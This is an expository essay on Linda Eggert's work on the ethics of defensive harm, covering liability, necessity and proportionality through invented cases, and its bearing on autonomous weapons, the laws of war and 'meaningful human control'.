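# Linda Eggert on the ethics of defensive harm and its bearing on military AI

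## When harming someone in defence is permissible

Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to kill or injure another person, but makes an exception for people under attack. The ethics of defensive harm is the part of moral philosophy that tries to explain this exception: who may use force, against whom, how much, and with how much harm to bystanders. Defensive harm includes both self-defence and other-defence, which means protecting someone else. Philosophers mostly argue about it through simple invented cases, but their conclusions bear on policing, war and, more recently, weapons that select their own targets.

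Linda Eggert, an assistant professor of philosophy at Stanford University, works across most of this range. The University of Oxford's page *Linda Eggert* records a doctorate there in 2021, fellowships at Harvard and Stanford, and a post as Early Career Fellow at Oxford from 2022, before the move to Stanford. In an early paper, *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* (2018), Eggert argued that standing to benefit has no moral relevance when the benefit is only protection from wrongful harm. "Supererogatory Rescues" (2023) and "Necessity and Other-Defence" (2024) appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Eggert also has a project called "The Ethics of Delegating to AI", which, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Linda Eggert*, examines what of moral significance might be lost when human decision-makers disappear, and whether people have a right against algorithmic decisions in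 some contexts. Eggert has twice won the American Philosophical Association's Frank Chapman Sharp Memorial Prize for unpublished work on the philosophy of war and peace. The 2023 prize was for "Duties to Rescue and Permissions to Harm". The 2025 prize, listed in the association's *APA announces Fall 2025 prize winners*, was for an essay whose title combines defensive harm and military AI, beginning "The Ethics of Defensive Harming and the Laws of War" and ending "in the Shadow of Autonomous Weapons".

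Eggert described the method behind this work in an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Eggert considers rights and fairness as well as consequences, and thinks no single theory fits every problem. The method starts with the concrete case and works out what is morally relevant in it. An agent who has justifiably overridden someone's rights may still have to make it up to that person, so the work does not end with a verdict on what to do. The approach relies heavily on judgements about cases, which are not always consistent with each other.

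### Rights, liability and the lesser evil

Eggert's *Necessity and Other-Defence* (2024) describes a case in which Villain is about to pull a lever that will drop Victim through a trap door into a crocodile swamp. Victim can survive only by pushing Villain away with some force. This push will make Villain knock over Bystander, who is innocent, and a crocodile will bite off two of Bystander's toes. A further version adds Rescuer, who can push Villain away without knocking Bystander over.

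Victim has a right not to be harmed. Philosophers usually take this right to put two kinds of duty on other people, a duty not to interfere and a duty to help. Villain is about to breach the first duty, Victim enforces it by pushing Villain away, and Rescuer may have the second. On Eggert's view, Victim's and Rescuer's permissions to act against Villain both rest directly on Victim's right. Because Victim and Rescuer have different means available, one of them may be permitted to do something that the other is not. Eggert disagrees here with Cécile Fabre, who has defended a view on which victims can transfer their permission to rescuers.

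Victim's push hurts two people, and the justification differs for each. Villain is liable to the harm, meaning that he has no right against it in these circumstances and the push does not wrong him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains, a culpable attacker of this kind has no grounds to complain about the harm, has no claim to compensation and may not fight back. Theorists dispute whether such a person forfeits a right by attacking or never had a right covering that situation, but on either view the push violates no right of Villain's.

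Bystander has done nothing to lose her right not to be harmed. If Victim may destroy two of her toes, it is because he prevents a much greater harm, which is a lesser-evil justification. Philosophers say that he infringes her right if he overrides it with justification, and violates it if he has none. Because she keeps the right, the harm averted must be substantially greater than the harm caused, as when destroying two toes saves a life. Bystander may also claim compensation afterwards. In *Compensating Beneficiaries* (2024), Eggert accepts that permissible infringements can create a duty to compensate, but adds that the person who caused the harm need not be the one who pays.

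### Necessity and proportionality

Even when someone is liable to defensive harm, the necessity requirement forbids more harm than it takes to avert the threat. If Victim could stop Villain by knocking him unconscious, Victim must not kill him. Eggert thinks this requirement keeps defensive force from becoming retribution. She also takes Rescuer's options into account when judging what Victim needs to do, unlike views that consider each defender alone.

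The idea of "least harm" needs some refinement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which Victim can save himself by pushing a culpable attacker off a ledge, which breaks the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, which breaks his own arm. Few people think Victim has to jump, even though a broken leg is worse than a broken arm. One influential answer is to discount harm to liable people, so the defender must choose the option with the least *morally discounted* harm. Chances of success also matter. A lethal shot with a 90 per cent chance of saving Victim may be necessary if breaking the attacker's arm has only a 10 per cent chance, but perhaps not if it has a 70 per cent chance.

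Defensive harm must be proportionate as well as necessary. Judging necessity means comparing the available ways of stopping a threat, while judging proportionality means comparing stopping it with leaving it alone. If the only way to escape a slap is to kill the attacker with a flamethrower, the killing is necessary but still plainly wrong, because it is disproportionate.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Narrow proportionality limits the harm a defender may do to someone who is liable, since liability to harm has limits. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable, such as Bystander. The wide test is far stricter. Killing one innocent person seems proportionate only if it saves considerably more innocent lives, but most people think someone under lethal attack by a gang may kill several of the attackers to save one life. Whether there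 is any upper limit on that number is unresolved, because if each killing is proportionate on its own, it is hard to see how all of them together could be disproportionate.

Philosophers also disagree about excuses. McMahan and others hold that a partly excused attacker, such as one acting under duress, is liable to less harm than a fully culpable one. Jonathan Quong finds this implausible. He imagines two men who set out to commit identical muggings, one of them under mild coercion from others, and doubts that the uncoerced man's victim may use any more force than the coerced man's victim.

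### The blameless driver

Villain is an easy case because he is wicked. To find out what makes a person liable, philosophers look at people who pose a threat without being wicked. The best-known example is McMahan's Conscientious Driver, who keeps his car in good repair and drives carefully. While he is driving to the cinema, a freak accident sends his car out of control towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save himself only by blowing up the car with a grenade, which would kill Driver.

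Driver is not to blame for anything, so on a view that bases liability on culpability, he keeps his right to life. McMahan bases liability on responsibility instead. Driver knew that driving carries a small risk to others and chose to drive anyway, and now either he or the pedestrian must die. McMahan thinks it is fairer for Driver to bear the harm, because the pedestrian made no such choice. When the harm cannot be split, McMahan thinks even a slight difference in responsibility can decide who should bear it. By contrast, a person whom the wind blows down a well onto someone trapped at the bottom has chosen nothing, so on this account she is not liable, even though her body will crush him.

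The account relies on a distinction between two standards of permissibility. Driver's trip was permissible relative to his evidence, meaning what he could reasonably believe, but not relative to all the facts, including the accident to come. Someone can therefore act reasonably throughout and still end up threatening a person who has a right to be safe.

Many philosophers deny that Driver is liable. Seth Lazar points out that people who walk beside roads can also foresee out-of-control cars, so the two parties might be in equal positions and perhaps ought to toss a coin. Eggert's version of the case avoids this objection by placing the pedestrian in a park or a pedestrian zone, far from where cars should be. Another objection is harder to answer. If a terrorist has secretly wired someone's phone to a bomb, McMahan says that the caller is not liable, because he had no reason to suspect danger.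 But phones can be rigged, just as cars can fail, and the difference looks like one of degree. A small difference in foreseeability seems a weak basis for deciding who may be killed. Quong argues instead that Driver is not liable because careful driving is a justified practice, nobody has a right that others refrain from it, and Driver never treats the pedestrian as someone without rights. Quong can still allow the pedestrian to throw the grenade, on the ground that people may give their own lives extra weight, but Driver may then fight back.

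Eggert works with McMahan's account and concludes from it that justifications based on liability "primarily serve to determine on whom unavoidable harms should fall." On this view, responsibility matters only because it marks a difference between the person who poses the threat and the person who faces it. In Driver's case the difference is "ever-so-slight", and it is simply his misfortune that it makes him the liable one. If liability meant deserving to suffer, the verdict on Driver would be absurd, since he doesn't deserve to suffer.

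So harm to a liable person is still bad, and others must keep it as small as they can. Eggert adds to the case a rescuer who can press a button to raise spike strips on the road, which would stop the car and only injure Driver. If the rescuer will press it, the pedestrian should not throw the grenade. If the pedestrian could save himself by injuring Driver and suffering a small harm himself, Eggert thinks he should accept that harm, because Driver bears so little responsibility. This does not depend on whether Driver really is liable. The same limit applies even to Villain, who is culpable. The purpose of pushing him is to get him away from the lever, and his guilt is not a reason to hurt him further once he is clear of it.

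### From the street to the battlefield

Revisionist just war theory applies the same moral principles to killing in war as to killing by individuals in defence of themselves or others. On this view, soldiers' moral rights and duties towards enemy soldiers and civilians depend on the moral status of the war, according to the symposium introduction quoted in the Shalom Hartman Institute's *Response to Benbaji and Statman's War by Agreement*.

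A threat is unjust if the person facing it is not liable to it. An invading soldier threatens people who have done nothing to lose their rights, so the threat is unjust, and if he is responsible for it, he is liable to defensive force. A defender who shoots at him threatens someone who is already liable, so that threat is not unjust and does not make the defender liable. The defender is in the same position as Victim above the swamp, and his uniform and rifle do not change this. A soldier fighting for a just cause therefore need not be liable to attack, although by the same reasoning he could become liable, for instance by turning his gun on prisoners.

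In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) applies the point to Ukraine, where the laws of war give Russian invaders and Ukrainian defenders the same permission to use lethal force, even against combatants who have kept their moral right not to be harmed. Eggert accepts that there are good reasons for the law to do so. Some soldiers on the unjust side also differ from Villain. Eggert mentions Russian troops whose superiors had duped them into believing that they would liberate Ukrainians from "fascist monsters", and observes that not all combatants who do wrong are to blame for it. Whether such soldiers are liable depends on the theory of liability, though this is an inference from the theories and not Eggert's own. If responsibility is enough for liability, a deceived soldier who knows that he is using lethal force can be liable without being to blame, much as Driver is. If liability requires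 culpability, he is not liable, and the defender who kills him needs some other justification.

Civilians raise the opposite difficulty, since many of them contribute to an unjust war. Fabre and McMahan reply that these contributions are mostly too small to make a person liable to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this reply with a case in which a man holds a woman down in a bathtub while 110 paid helpers each pour in a litre of water. It takes 100 litres to drown her, so no single litre makes a difference, yet it seems that she may kill a helper if she has to. Critics also say that revisionists ignore the collective reality of war. Eggert concedes that defenders seldom act alone, and sees this as a reason to work out how individual principles apply to several people at once.

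Eggert adopts the International Committee of the Red Cross's working definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. This excludes a drone whose pilot picks the target from a distance. Autonomous weapons are already in use, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that they have killed both soldiers and civilians in Ukraine. In *Autonomised Harming* (2023), Eggert uses her own, broader term, autonomised harming, for delegating to artificial intelligence decisions about whether and whom to harm, which includes self-driving cars as well as weapons. In *Handle With Care*, she proposes testing autonomous weapons by whether they would be able to spare people who have moral rights not to be harmed. On the revisionist view, those people include many soldiers.

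## Liability and the laws of war: why lawful targeting is not enough

In *Handle With Care*, Eggert argues that using an autonomous weapon might be seriously wrong even if it complied perfectly with the laws of war, because those laws permit a great deal of wrongful killing. Most critics of autonomous weapons treat the laws as the right standard and predict that machines will fail to meet it. For example, a sensor might not be able to distinguish a child waving a toy gun from a soldier with a real one. The roboticist Ron Arkin has written that such systems must comply with the same laws as humans or be kept off the battlefield.

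### What the law permits, and why

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The laws of war let both sides kill enemy soldiers, and civilians as a side effect, whatever they are fighting for.
2. Some of the people killed in this way are not liable to be killed.
3. The law is still defensible, because human soldiers act under duress and in ignorance.
4. Machines have no such excuses.
5. So the legal permission should not extend to machines.

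The legal principle of distinction requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim their attacks only at combatants and military objects. A separate principle, proportionality, covers civilians who die as a side effect. Article 51(5) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Unlike moral proportionality, the legal test weighs civilian deaths against military advantage rather than harm averted, and an army can gain a military advantage even in a war it should not have started.

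The laws of war therefore permit Russian soldiers in Ukraine to kill civilians, provided that they do not intend the deaths and judge them necessary and proportionate to what Russia gains. Eggert calls this morally absurd, since no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal. The law also permits Russian soldiers to target Ukrainian soldiers who have not lost their moral right not to be killed.

Eggert accepts such a law for several reasons. It is often hard to establish whose cause is just, and soldiers under fire can rarely work out which of their enemies have kept their rights. Some soldiers fight under duress or believe their superiors' lies, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people from defending their own lives. By long-standing convention, soldiers also do not answer for the justice of their war, and abandoning that convention might destabilise a fragile system.

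A robot cannot be innocent or culpable. It may have poor information, but it does not struggle to do the right thing as a terrified conscript does, and it has no life of its own to defend. Eggert concludes that it makes no sense to give robots an allowance that the law makes for people.

The premises don't fully support this conclusion, because only some of the reasons for the law, namely duress and deception, concern the soldier's predicament. Doubt about whose cause is just is a reason for neutrality in any rules that both sides have to accept, and it would remain even if no humans were left on the battlefield. The same is true of the worry about stability, which Eggert mentions but sets aside. The argument would be complete only if these other reasons were too weak to support the permission without the soldier's excuses.

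Critics call revisionists incoherent for saying that many killings in war are wrong but should stay legal, and call their moral theory irrelevant if it makes no difference to the law. In another paper from 2022, Eggert answers both charges with a distinction from debates about justice, between fundamental principles and rules of regulation. Fundamental principles state what morality requires, while people adopt rules of regulation for the effects they will have in actual conditions. A speed limit, for example, can be justified even if driving slightly faster is not always wrong. If the laws of war are like rules of regulation, they can permit killings that the principles condemn without contradiction. It also follows that a new kind of fighting could call for new rules even if the principles stay the same, though applying this point to machines is an inference.

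### Stricter than for soldiers, and different from cars

In 2023 Eggert made a parallel argument about autonomised harming in general. She thinks the rules that bind a human being would be too permissive for a machine in the same position, because some of what people are permitted to do depends on their being people.

A person who could save five strangers only by giving up her own life is permitted to refuse. It is much less clear that her self-driving car may put her first, since the state has to treat all its citizens' lives as equally valuable and may have to make cars minimise harm impartially. Eggert calls this the Problem of Partiality, and leaves open whether manufacturers, regulators or owners should decide how a car distributes risk. But if regulators must forbid a car to do for its passenger what she could permissibly do for herself, the car and the passenger are subject to different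 rules. Eggert likewise thinks weapons must be subject to considerably stricter rules than soldiers, because a soldier may have an excuse for killing someone who is not liable, and a weapon cannot have one.

Eggert calls the resulting position Double Divergence. The rules for machines differ from the rules for people in the same situation, and they also differ between kinds of machine. On the revisionist view, the same principles of defensive harm apply to people whether they are driving or fighting in a war. Machines do not share one set of principles, because a self-driving car should minimise harm overall while an autonomous weapon should attack only people who are liable.

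Both parts of this argument are open to question. A deceived soldier who kills a defender still acts wrongly, even if nobody should blame him, so his excuse does not show that morality allows soldiers more than it allows weapons. It does give the law a reason to treat him leniently, which is all the argument in *Handle With Care* requires. Partiality is different, because a person who refuses to die for five strangers does nothing wrong. The contrast between cars and weapons may also be shallower than it looks. A single principle, that machines must respect people's rights and otherwise keep harm low, might produce both rules, because many people on a battlefield are liable to be killed and hardly anyone on an ordinary road is.

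### People launch the weapons

People start wars and launch the weapons, even autonomous ones. A Russian officer who launches an autonomous drone may be as badly deceived as any rifleman. If the law is right to let him fire a shell that will kill innocent people, it is not obvious why it should forbid him to use the drone.

Eggert replies to this objection that a law can be adequate for human conduct without being adequate for autonomised conduct, and that we must settle what counts as just harming by a machine before asking when people may justly use one. She is right that a justification for letting people kill does not automatically justify letting them delegate the killing. But this leaves open whether delegating it is justified, and the officer knows no more about the war with one weapon than with another.

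A better answer, inferred from Eggert's premises, is that autonomy moves the decision to people with weaker excuses. A rifleman may have a second to react, while the people who write the targeting software or choose where to send the drone may have weeks, and most of them are in no danger. It seems fair to expect more of them. But the crew of a long-range missile is also fairly safe, so this answer supports a stricter rule for killing at a distance, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

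The legal theorist Adil Haque has defended the view that the laws of war give soldiers no permission to kill, only immunity from prosecution if they fight within the rules. In *Law and Morality in Humanitarian Intervention*, Eggert (2022) mentions both this reading and the one on which soldiers do have permission, and says that the paper's argument doesn't depend on which is right. The choice does seem to matter for machines. Nobody can prosecute a drone, so any immunity must belong to the people behind it, and we should then examine their excuses.

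### A sensor cannot see a just cause

It is hard to see how any machine could apply Eggert's moral test and spare people who have not forfeited their rights. A camera can recognise a uniform or a rifle, but not whether the person carrying it poses an unjust threat. Suppose Russia and Ukraine each launch the same model of drone, with the same software, set to attack the other side's uniform. Only the Ukrainian drone will mostly hit people who pose an unjust threat, and better sensors would not change this. Each side could program in its own judgement of the war, but then every army's weapons would treat the enemy as liable.

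A law that has to bind both sides cannot settle the matter either. Eggert's work on humanitarian intervention makes the difficulty look worse. Eggert concludes that international law is too indeterminate about the use of force to let us devise rules that protect human rights, even in wars fought to stop atrocities. Those wars aim to protect human rights, and the justice of their cause should be clearer than usual. *Handle With Care* also concedes that individual liability is notoriously difficult to determine.

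The moral test would therefore make a poor targeting rule, but it still supports the claim that a weapon can pass every legal test and kill people who have a right to live. A treaty could respond to that claim by forbidding machines to target people at all, which would not require deciding who is liable.

### Regulating uses instead of weapons

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that existing law can already deal with autonomous weapons because it regulates how people use weapons, not what weapons can recognise. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions and to choose means that minimise civilian harm. Both articles place duties on people. On Wood's view, a weapon does not attack anyone in the legal sense;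 it carries out a process that a combatant has started. A bomb cannot recognise a civilian either, and nobody thinks this makes every bombing unlawful. If an anti-tank weapon sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks, the commander must take this into account when deciding where to use it.

Wood also thinks critics exaggerate what the law demands. Soldiers surrender by making recognised gestures, such as laying down their arms and raising their hands, and machines can detect these. The law protects enemies who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, but it judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench, for example, has to notice things that a pilot overhead could not.

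Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside, including secretaries and cleaners, and Wood stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the law would require the attacker to use the drone, because it is expected to kill fewer civilians and, with either weapon, the attacker is targeting the command centre and knows that some civilians will die. This is Wood's reply to the worry that shooting a cleaner by mistake is worse than killing her in an explosion aimed at the building.

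This is a good answer to people who expect autonomous weapons to break the law, but not to Eggert, who assumes that they will comply. Wood specifies how many civilians are in the building, but not whose army is attacking it or why. If the attackers are invaders, the officers inside are defending their country and are not liable, so on Eggert's view using either weapon is wrong.

Even so, the example shows a risk in making the rules stricter for machines alone. Suppose the invaders will attack whether or not it is just. If a treaty forbids the drone but leaves the bomb lawful, they will use the bomb, and more innocent people will die. But Eggert mentions in later work that states may be more willing to go to war if they can send robots, which counts in favor of stricter rules. An invented case cannot settle which effect would be larger, because that is an empirical question.

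Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) challenge legal compliance as a standard in a rather different way. In *Programmed to Obey*, they oppose autonomous weapons even if these weapons follow the rules on fighting better than human soldiers do.

### Why human control does not settle it

Governments and campaigners often propose keeping these weapons under "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch has said that requiring such control would resolve many of the moral and legal concerns. Eggert disagrees in *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, a chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024). She uses the phrase to mean direct, real-time control over decisions about life and death.

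An operator with that kind of control can stop a malfunctioning weapon from firing on civilians, or call off a strike that would kill too many. This helps the weapon comply with the law, but Eggert considers the law an inadequate standard. A Russian operator who carefully approves only lawful strikes still kills Ukrainian soldiers who have kept their rights. The larger task, which Eggert calls the Broad Compliance Problem, is to make autonomous weapons comply with whatever moral principles apply to them. Control cannot ensure this until someone has worked out what those principles are.

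But the Russian operator is also a problem for Eggert. If he approves every strike, a human with human excuses is again making the decision, and it is unclear why the law should treat his drone more strictly than his rifle. *Handle With Care* argues that the problem persists under human control, and it does, but apparently only in the way that it already exists for rifles.

Eggert also doubts whether control and autonomy are compatible. If a person must control each attack, the weapon is no longer autonomous, so demanding human control amounts to demanding a ban on autonomous weapons. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think the two can coexist because people can exercise control at other levels, such as by deciding whether to deploy a weapon and which tasks to give it. Eggert objects that this simply defines autonomy as compatible with control. People worry about controlling autonomous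 weapons, but not kitchen knives, because of what the weapons may do after someone has activated them.

Part of this dispute is verbal, since each side can use "control" in its own sense. The practical issue is whether anyone can intervene after launch, and Eggert identifies a trade-off between intervention and speed. Militaries want these weapons partly for their superhuman speed, and waiting for a person to intervene loses some of that speed.

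### The options, and the talks in Geneva

*Handle With Care* takes no final stance on banning autonomous weapons, but Eggert offers their opponents an argument that would still hold if the technology improved. She also thinks that rules for these weapons are worth having even if nobody should use them, just as it is sensible to limit the destruction in wars that nobody should fight.

One option is to keep the present law for human soldiers and write a stricter one for machines that would permit harm only when the human targets are overwhelmingly likely to be liable. Eggert doubts this is feasible, partly because autonomy comes in degrees and is hard to define. She leans towards giving human rights law a larger role in war. Human rights law is closer to the idea that each individual has rights, and it also applies to policing and counterterrorism, where states might use the same weapons. Argentina,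 Austria and Mexico are among the states that have appealed to it in international talks, while India and Israel have opposed this. But its relationship to the laws of war is fiercely contested, and human rights law would not make it easier for a machine to identify who is liable.

Eggert suggests that as long as such a framework is out of reach, states could limit autonomous weapons to attacking physical property or to using non-lethal force, such as sound waves or lasers that do not blind. Under a property-only rule, nobody would need to judge liability, but many military objects have people in them. Wood points out that most existing autonomous weapons are designed to destroy things like tanks, aircraft and ships, so a rule that counted a crewed tank as property would still allow much of the killing. To do what Eggert wants, the rule would have to forbid attacks on occupied vehicles, which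 would rule out many weapons that armies already have. Non-lethal force would spare lives, though it can still wrong a person who is not liable to any harm.

Autonomous weapons have already killed people in Ukraine, where Wood describes broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in many roles. States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. An April assessment in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blames much of their failure to agree on common measures on their attempt to separate acceptable from unacceptable weapons by "meaningful human control".

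States have also disagreed about whether they need new law. When Eggert wrote *Handle With Care* in 2022, the United States, Russia and India were resisting negotiations on a binding instrument, arguing that the existing laws of war were sufficient. Eggert disagrees, and argues that any new binding instrument should protect individuals far more than those laws do.

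## Necessity, proportionality and rescue

Even a weapon that attacked only liable people could use too much force. Necessity limits what a defender may do to someone who is liable. In war, a defender is rarely the only one who could stop a threat. *Necessity and Other-Defence* is about how the limit works when several people could stop the same attack. The paper does not discuss AI, so applying it to machines is an inference.

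### Whose options count

Suppose X can stop an attacker by inflicting either ten units of harm or five, and Y can stop the same attack by inflicting three. On the agent-centred view, we look at each defender's options separately, so X may inflict five units whether or not Y is present, and Y may inflict three. On the target-centred view, which Eggert defends, we look at both defenders' options together. If Y is able and willing to act, nobody may inflict more than three units, so X must hold back. The requirement binds X and Y as individuals rather than as a group, but what X may do depends on what Y can do.

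Eggert's main reason against the agent-centred view is that defensive harm is only a means of averting threats. In the spike-strip case, the pedestrian and the rescuer would each do the least harmful thing they can, so the agent-centred view does not distinguish between killing Driver and injuring him. That seems wrong if the point of the harm is to stop the car.

She also points out that what a defender needs to do already depends on luck, such as whether the attacker is easy to hurt or a weapon is within reach. The presence of a bystander with a less harmful option is another such circumstance. The comparison isn't perfect, because a bystander has to decide to help, but Eggert allows for this by assuming that the rescuer is willing.

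Michael Robillard has argued that victims may use excessive force to defend their honour, just as they may fight back when resistance is hopeless. Eggert replies that hopeless resistance is permissible because the attacker's determination to do wrong is what makes it hopeless. That determination does not justify using excessive force when someone else could have stopped the attacker with less. Eggert adds that if honour matters at all, defending it is a further aim of the defender, to be weighed in judging whether the force is proportionate.

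Philosophers also disagree about why unnecessary harm is wrong. Some make necessity a condition of liability, so that Driver is liable only to be injured and using the grenade would wrong him. Others think he may be liable to be killed even though killing him is impermissible. Quong thinks that a defender who blows off all four of an attacker's limbs, when one would have been enough, violates the attacker's right to be rescued, because the defender could have saved the other three without any sacrifice. *Rescue and necessity* (2023) answers Quong with cases in which the right at stake seems more stringent than a right to be rescued. Eggert doesn't need to take a side in this dispute, but it probably affects how much risk a defender must accept for an attacker's sake, since people usually have no duty to rescue when helping would require a large sacrifice.

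A victim often can't tell whether help is coming. He may then use lethal force if his evidence suggests it is necessary, even if it is unnecessary given all the facts. How long he must wait for help depends on what he stands to lose. In one of Eggert's cases, a trolley will kill Victim unless he diverts it onto a track where it will break Bystander's leg. Rescuer could stop the trolley without harming anyone but is taking her time. Victim may divert it. But if the trolley would only break Victim's legs, and diverting it would break Bystander's foot, he may have to wait and risk the injury, because he would recover.

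Victims may also have to make help more likely, for instance by persuading a rescuer to act. Eggert extends this to states. If country A could stop an aggressor only by a military intervention that would kill many innocent people, and country B could do so through diplomatic pressure, A may have to press B to act first.

In a sudden lethal attack, the two views will usually permit the same thing, because the victim can seldom count on anyone else. They permit different things mainly when defenders can plan together, as armies and police forces do.

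### Choosing between victims

The target-centred rule compares different means to one end but does not determine whom to save. In the case Eggert calls Trap Doors, two innocent victims stand above crocodiles in different places, each threatened by a different villain. Rescuer can save Victim A by killing Villain A, or Victim B by breaking Villain B's finger, but cannot save both.

Kieran Oberman thinks necessity requires Rescuer to save B. He describes the end as saving a life, and on that description killing Villain A is an unnecessarily harmful way to achieve it. Eggert replies that saving A and saving B are separate ends because A and B are separate people. She concludes that Rescuer may flip a coin, since A and B are both innocent and both villains are liable.

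Oberman would say that giving A an equal chance isn't worth killing someone for. This reply is serious, especially given Eggert's own premise that harm to liable people is bad and that defenders must keep it low. But even if Oberman is right about what Rescuer should do, Eggert's claim about necessity still holds, because a duty other than necessity could require the less harmful rescue.

### When proportionate harm is unnecessary

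Trap Door II, Eggert's crocodile case in which Bystander loses two toes, satisfies wide proportionality. In Trap Door III, Rescuer can spare Bystander this harm. Victim's push is still proportionate, because losing two toes is minor compared with losing a life, but it is no longer necessary, so Victim must not push if Rescuer will act.

Eggert thinks Victim should still let Rescuer act instead if Rescuer's push would make a different bystander lose one toe, since both bystanders are innocent and nothing else distinguishes them.

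A rescuer can also have a permissible way to defend a victim who has none himself. If Victim can escape a trolley only by sending it towards five innocent people, he must let it hit him. But if Rescuer can send it down a third track, where it will only bruise someone, Rescuer should do so.

Proportionality is harder to judge when self-defence would provoke other people to do wrong. Suppose Villain is about to chop off Victim's arms, and Villain's friends will chop off the arms of five other people if Victim fights back. Eggert says that Victim's defence is still proportionate, because the friends are responsible for what they do, and their wrongful reaction counts for little. She lacks the space to defend this view fully, and it is hard to accept when many more people would be harmed. If an army knows the enemy will massacre a village in reprisal, it can hardly justify giving those deaths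 almost no weight.

### A machine beside the soldier

In a hypothetical case, an invader who is liable to defensive harm is shooting at a soldier defending her country. She can stop him only by killing him, but a machine covering the same street could stop him by wounding him in the leg. She knows the machine will fire in time, and nobody else is nearby.

On the agent-centred view, she may kill him. Applied to this case, Eggert's principle requires her to leave him to the machine, so it favours the machine's shot over hers. The principle can also rule out a machine's use of force. If a drone could stop someone only by killing him, and soldiers could safely capture him, the drone should not fire.

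The machine could be a further defender, like Rescuer, or another of the soldier's means, like a second gun. If she controls it, both views give the same answer, because wounding him is one of her own options. If another unit has sent it and it fires without her, its ability to wound him matters only on the target-centred view. Eggert writes about defensive *agents*, but her reasons don't seem to depend on whether a machine is an agent in the relevant sense. If a sensor raised the spike strips automatically, the pedestrian would have no more need of the grenade than if a person had pressed the button.

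The classification does matter for who has a duty to intervene. Eggert thinks rescuers may have to intervene to spare targets and bystanders, and it is hard to see how a machine could owe anyone that duty. It would presumably fall on the people who can send the machine. A soldier with a second to react may shoot if she isn't sure what the machine will do. Her commander can test it beforehand, tell her what it can do, and decide where to put it, so the principle requires more of the commander than of her.

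Eggert's rule is hard to apply to the two shots because their aim can be described in more than one way. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, points out that soldiers are fighting the threat from an enemy state as well as the people shooting at them, and that killing any one soldier usually contributes little to defeating that state. Wounding the invader is enough if the aim is only to save the soldier's life, but if the aim is also to keep the invader out of the war, a wound that heals in a month may achieve less than killing him. Since the rule applies only once the aim is fixed, an army could evade it by describing the aim too broadly.

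Lazar also describes a case in which three attackers each threaten a different person. Each victim would have to kill to survive alone, but together the three could subdue all the attackers without killing anyone. Lazar considers applying necessity to the group, whereas Eggert applies it to individuals but takes into account what others can do. On both approaches, coordination can make killing unnecessary. If networked machines coordinate better than frightened people, they may have more nonlethal options, and whoever deploys them would have fewer grounds for letting them kill.

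### A robot has no life to protect

Necessity doesn't always require the least harmful option, because the chance of success also counts. In one of Lazar's examples, disarming an attacker breaks the attacker's rib and has a 50 per cent chance of saving the defender, while shooting the attacker dead has a 90 per cent chance. When the defender's life is at stake, the extra 40 percentage points may justify killing the attacker instead of breaking a rib.

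If a robot takes the defender's place and nobody else is in danger, the extra 40 points only improve the chance of keeping the robot. We can infer from Lazar's account that the most familiar reason for quick lethal force, that the defender could die by hesitating, no longer applies.

Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, uses this to argue against lethal autonomous weapons. He grants their supporters' claims that they aim better than people, process information faster, don't panic, and can move closer to a suspect to make sure. But he argues that such machines could usually disable enemies without killing them, by aiming at their limbs or lower torso. A military casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, and an army can win by causing nonlethal casualties. If killing adds nothing, it breaches necessity, so improving the machines' abilities weakens the case for making them lethal.

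Wood thinks this is a legal problem as well as a moral one. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and Article 36 requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. So he puts the burden on states to show that lethality brings a real military advantage. He treats autonomous systems as weapons, not as a new class of soldier. The law may allow a soldier to shoot to kill in circumstances where it would still forbid a weapon designed to make death certain.

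Wood acknowledges that the argument depends on the machines being as good as their supporters claim. He also admits that if lethal machines did fight more effectively, necessity might permit them. Wounds to the leg can be fatal, and many armed drones carry missiles, which can't be aimed at a knee. On missiles, he replies that a machine could ask a person for permission before using lethal force. But he would let that person give blanket permission in advance, after which the machine could decide when to kill, and this would allow much of what the argument was supposed to rule out.

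The trade-off between the two sides' risks limits the argument further, because machines will often be protecting people. If a robot guarding a patrol tries to disable an attacker and fails, a soldier may die, and her life counts even though the robot's survival does not. The argument is strongest for a machine operating alone against someone who threatens only the machine.

Machines might also make the evidence-relative standard more demanding. Lazar observes that a defender who knew exactly where to aim could nearly always disable an attacker without killing. He thinks we should judge necessity by what a reasonable person could know, since otherwise almost no killing in self-defence would be justified. People who deploy a machine that can work out where to aim would be less able to claim they didn't know how to avoid killing.

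### Civilians who stand to benefit

In 2018, Eggert examined the argument that the people a humanitarian intervention is meant to rescue have weaker protection against being harmed by it, because they stand to benefit. Eggert calls this the Beneficiary Principle and finds versions of it in the work of McMahan, Gerhard Øverland and Kai Draper. Eggert did not discuss machines, but a similar argument could be made about autonomous weapons. Their supporters often say that precision will benefit civilians, and one might infer that civilians should therefore accept some of the risk.

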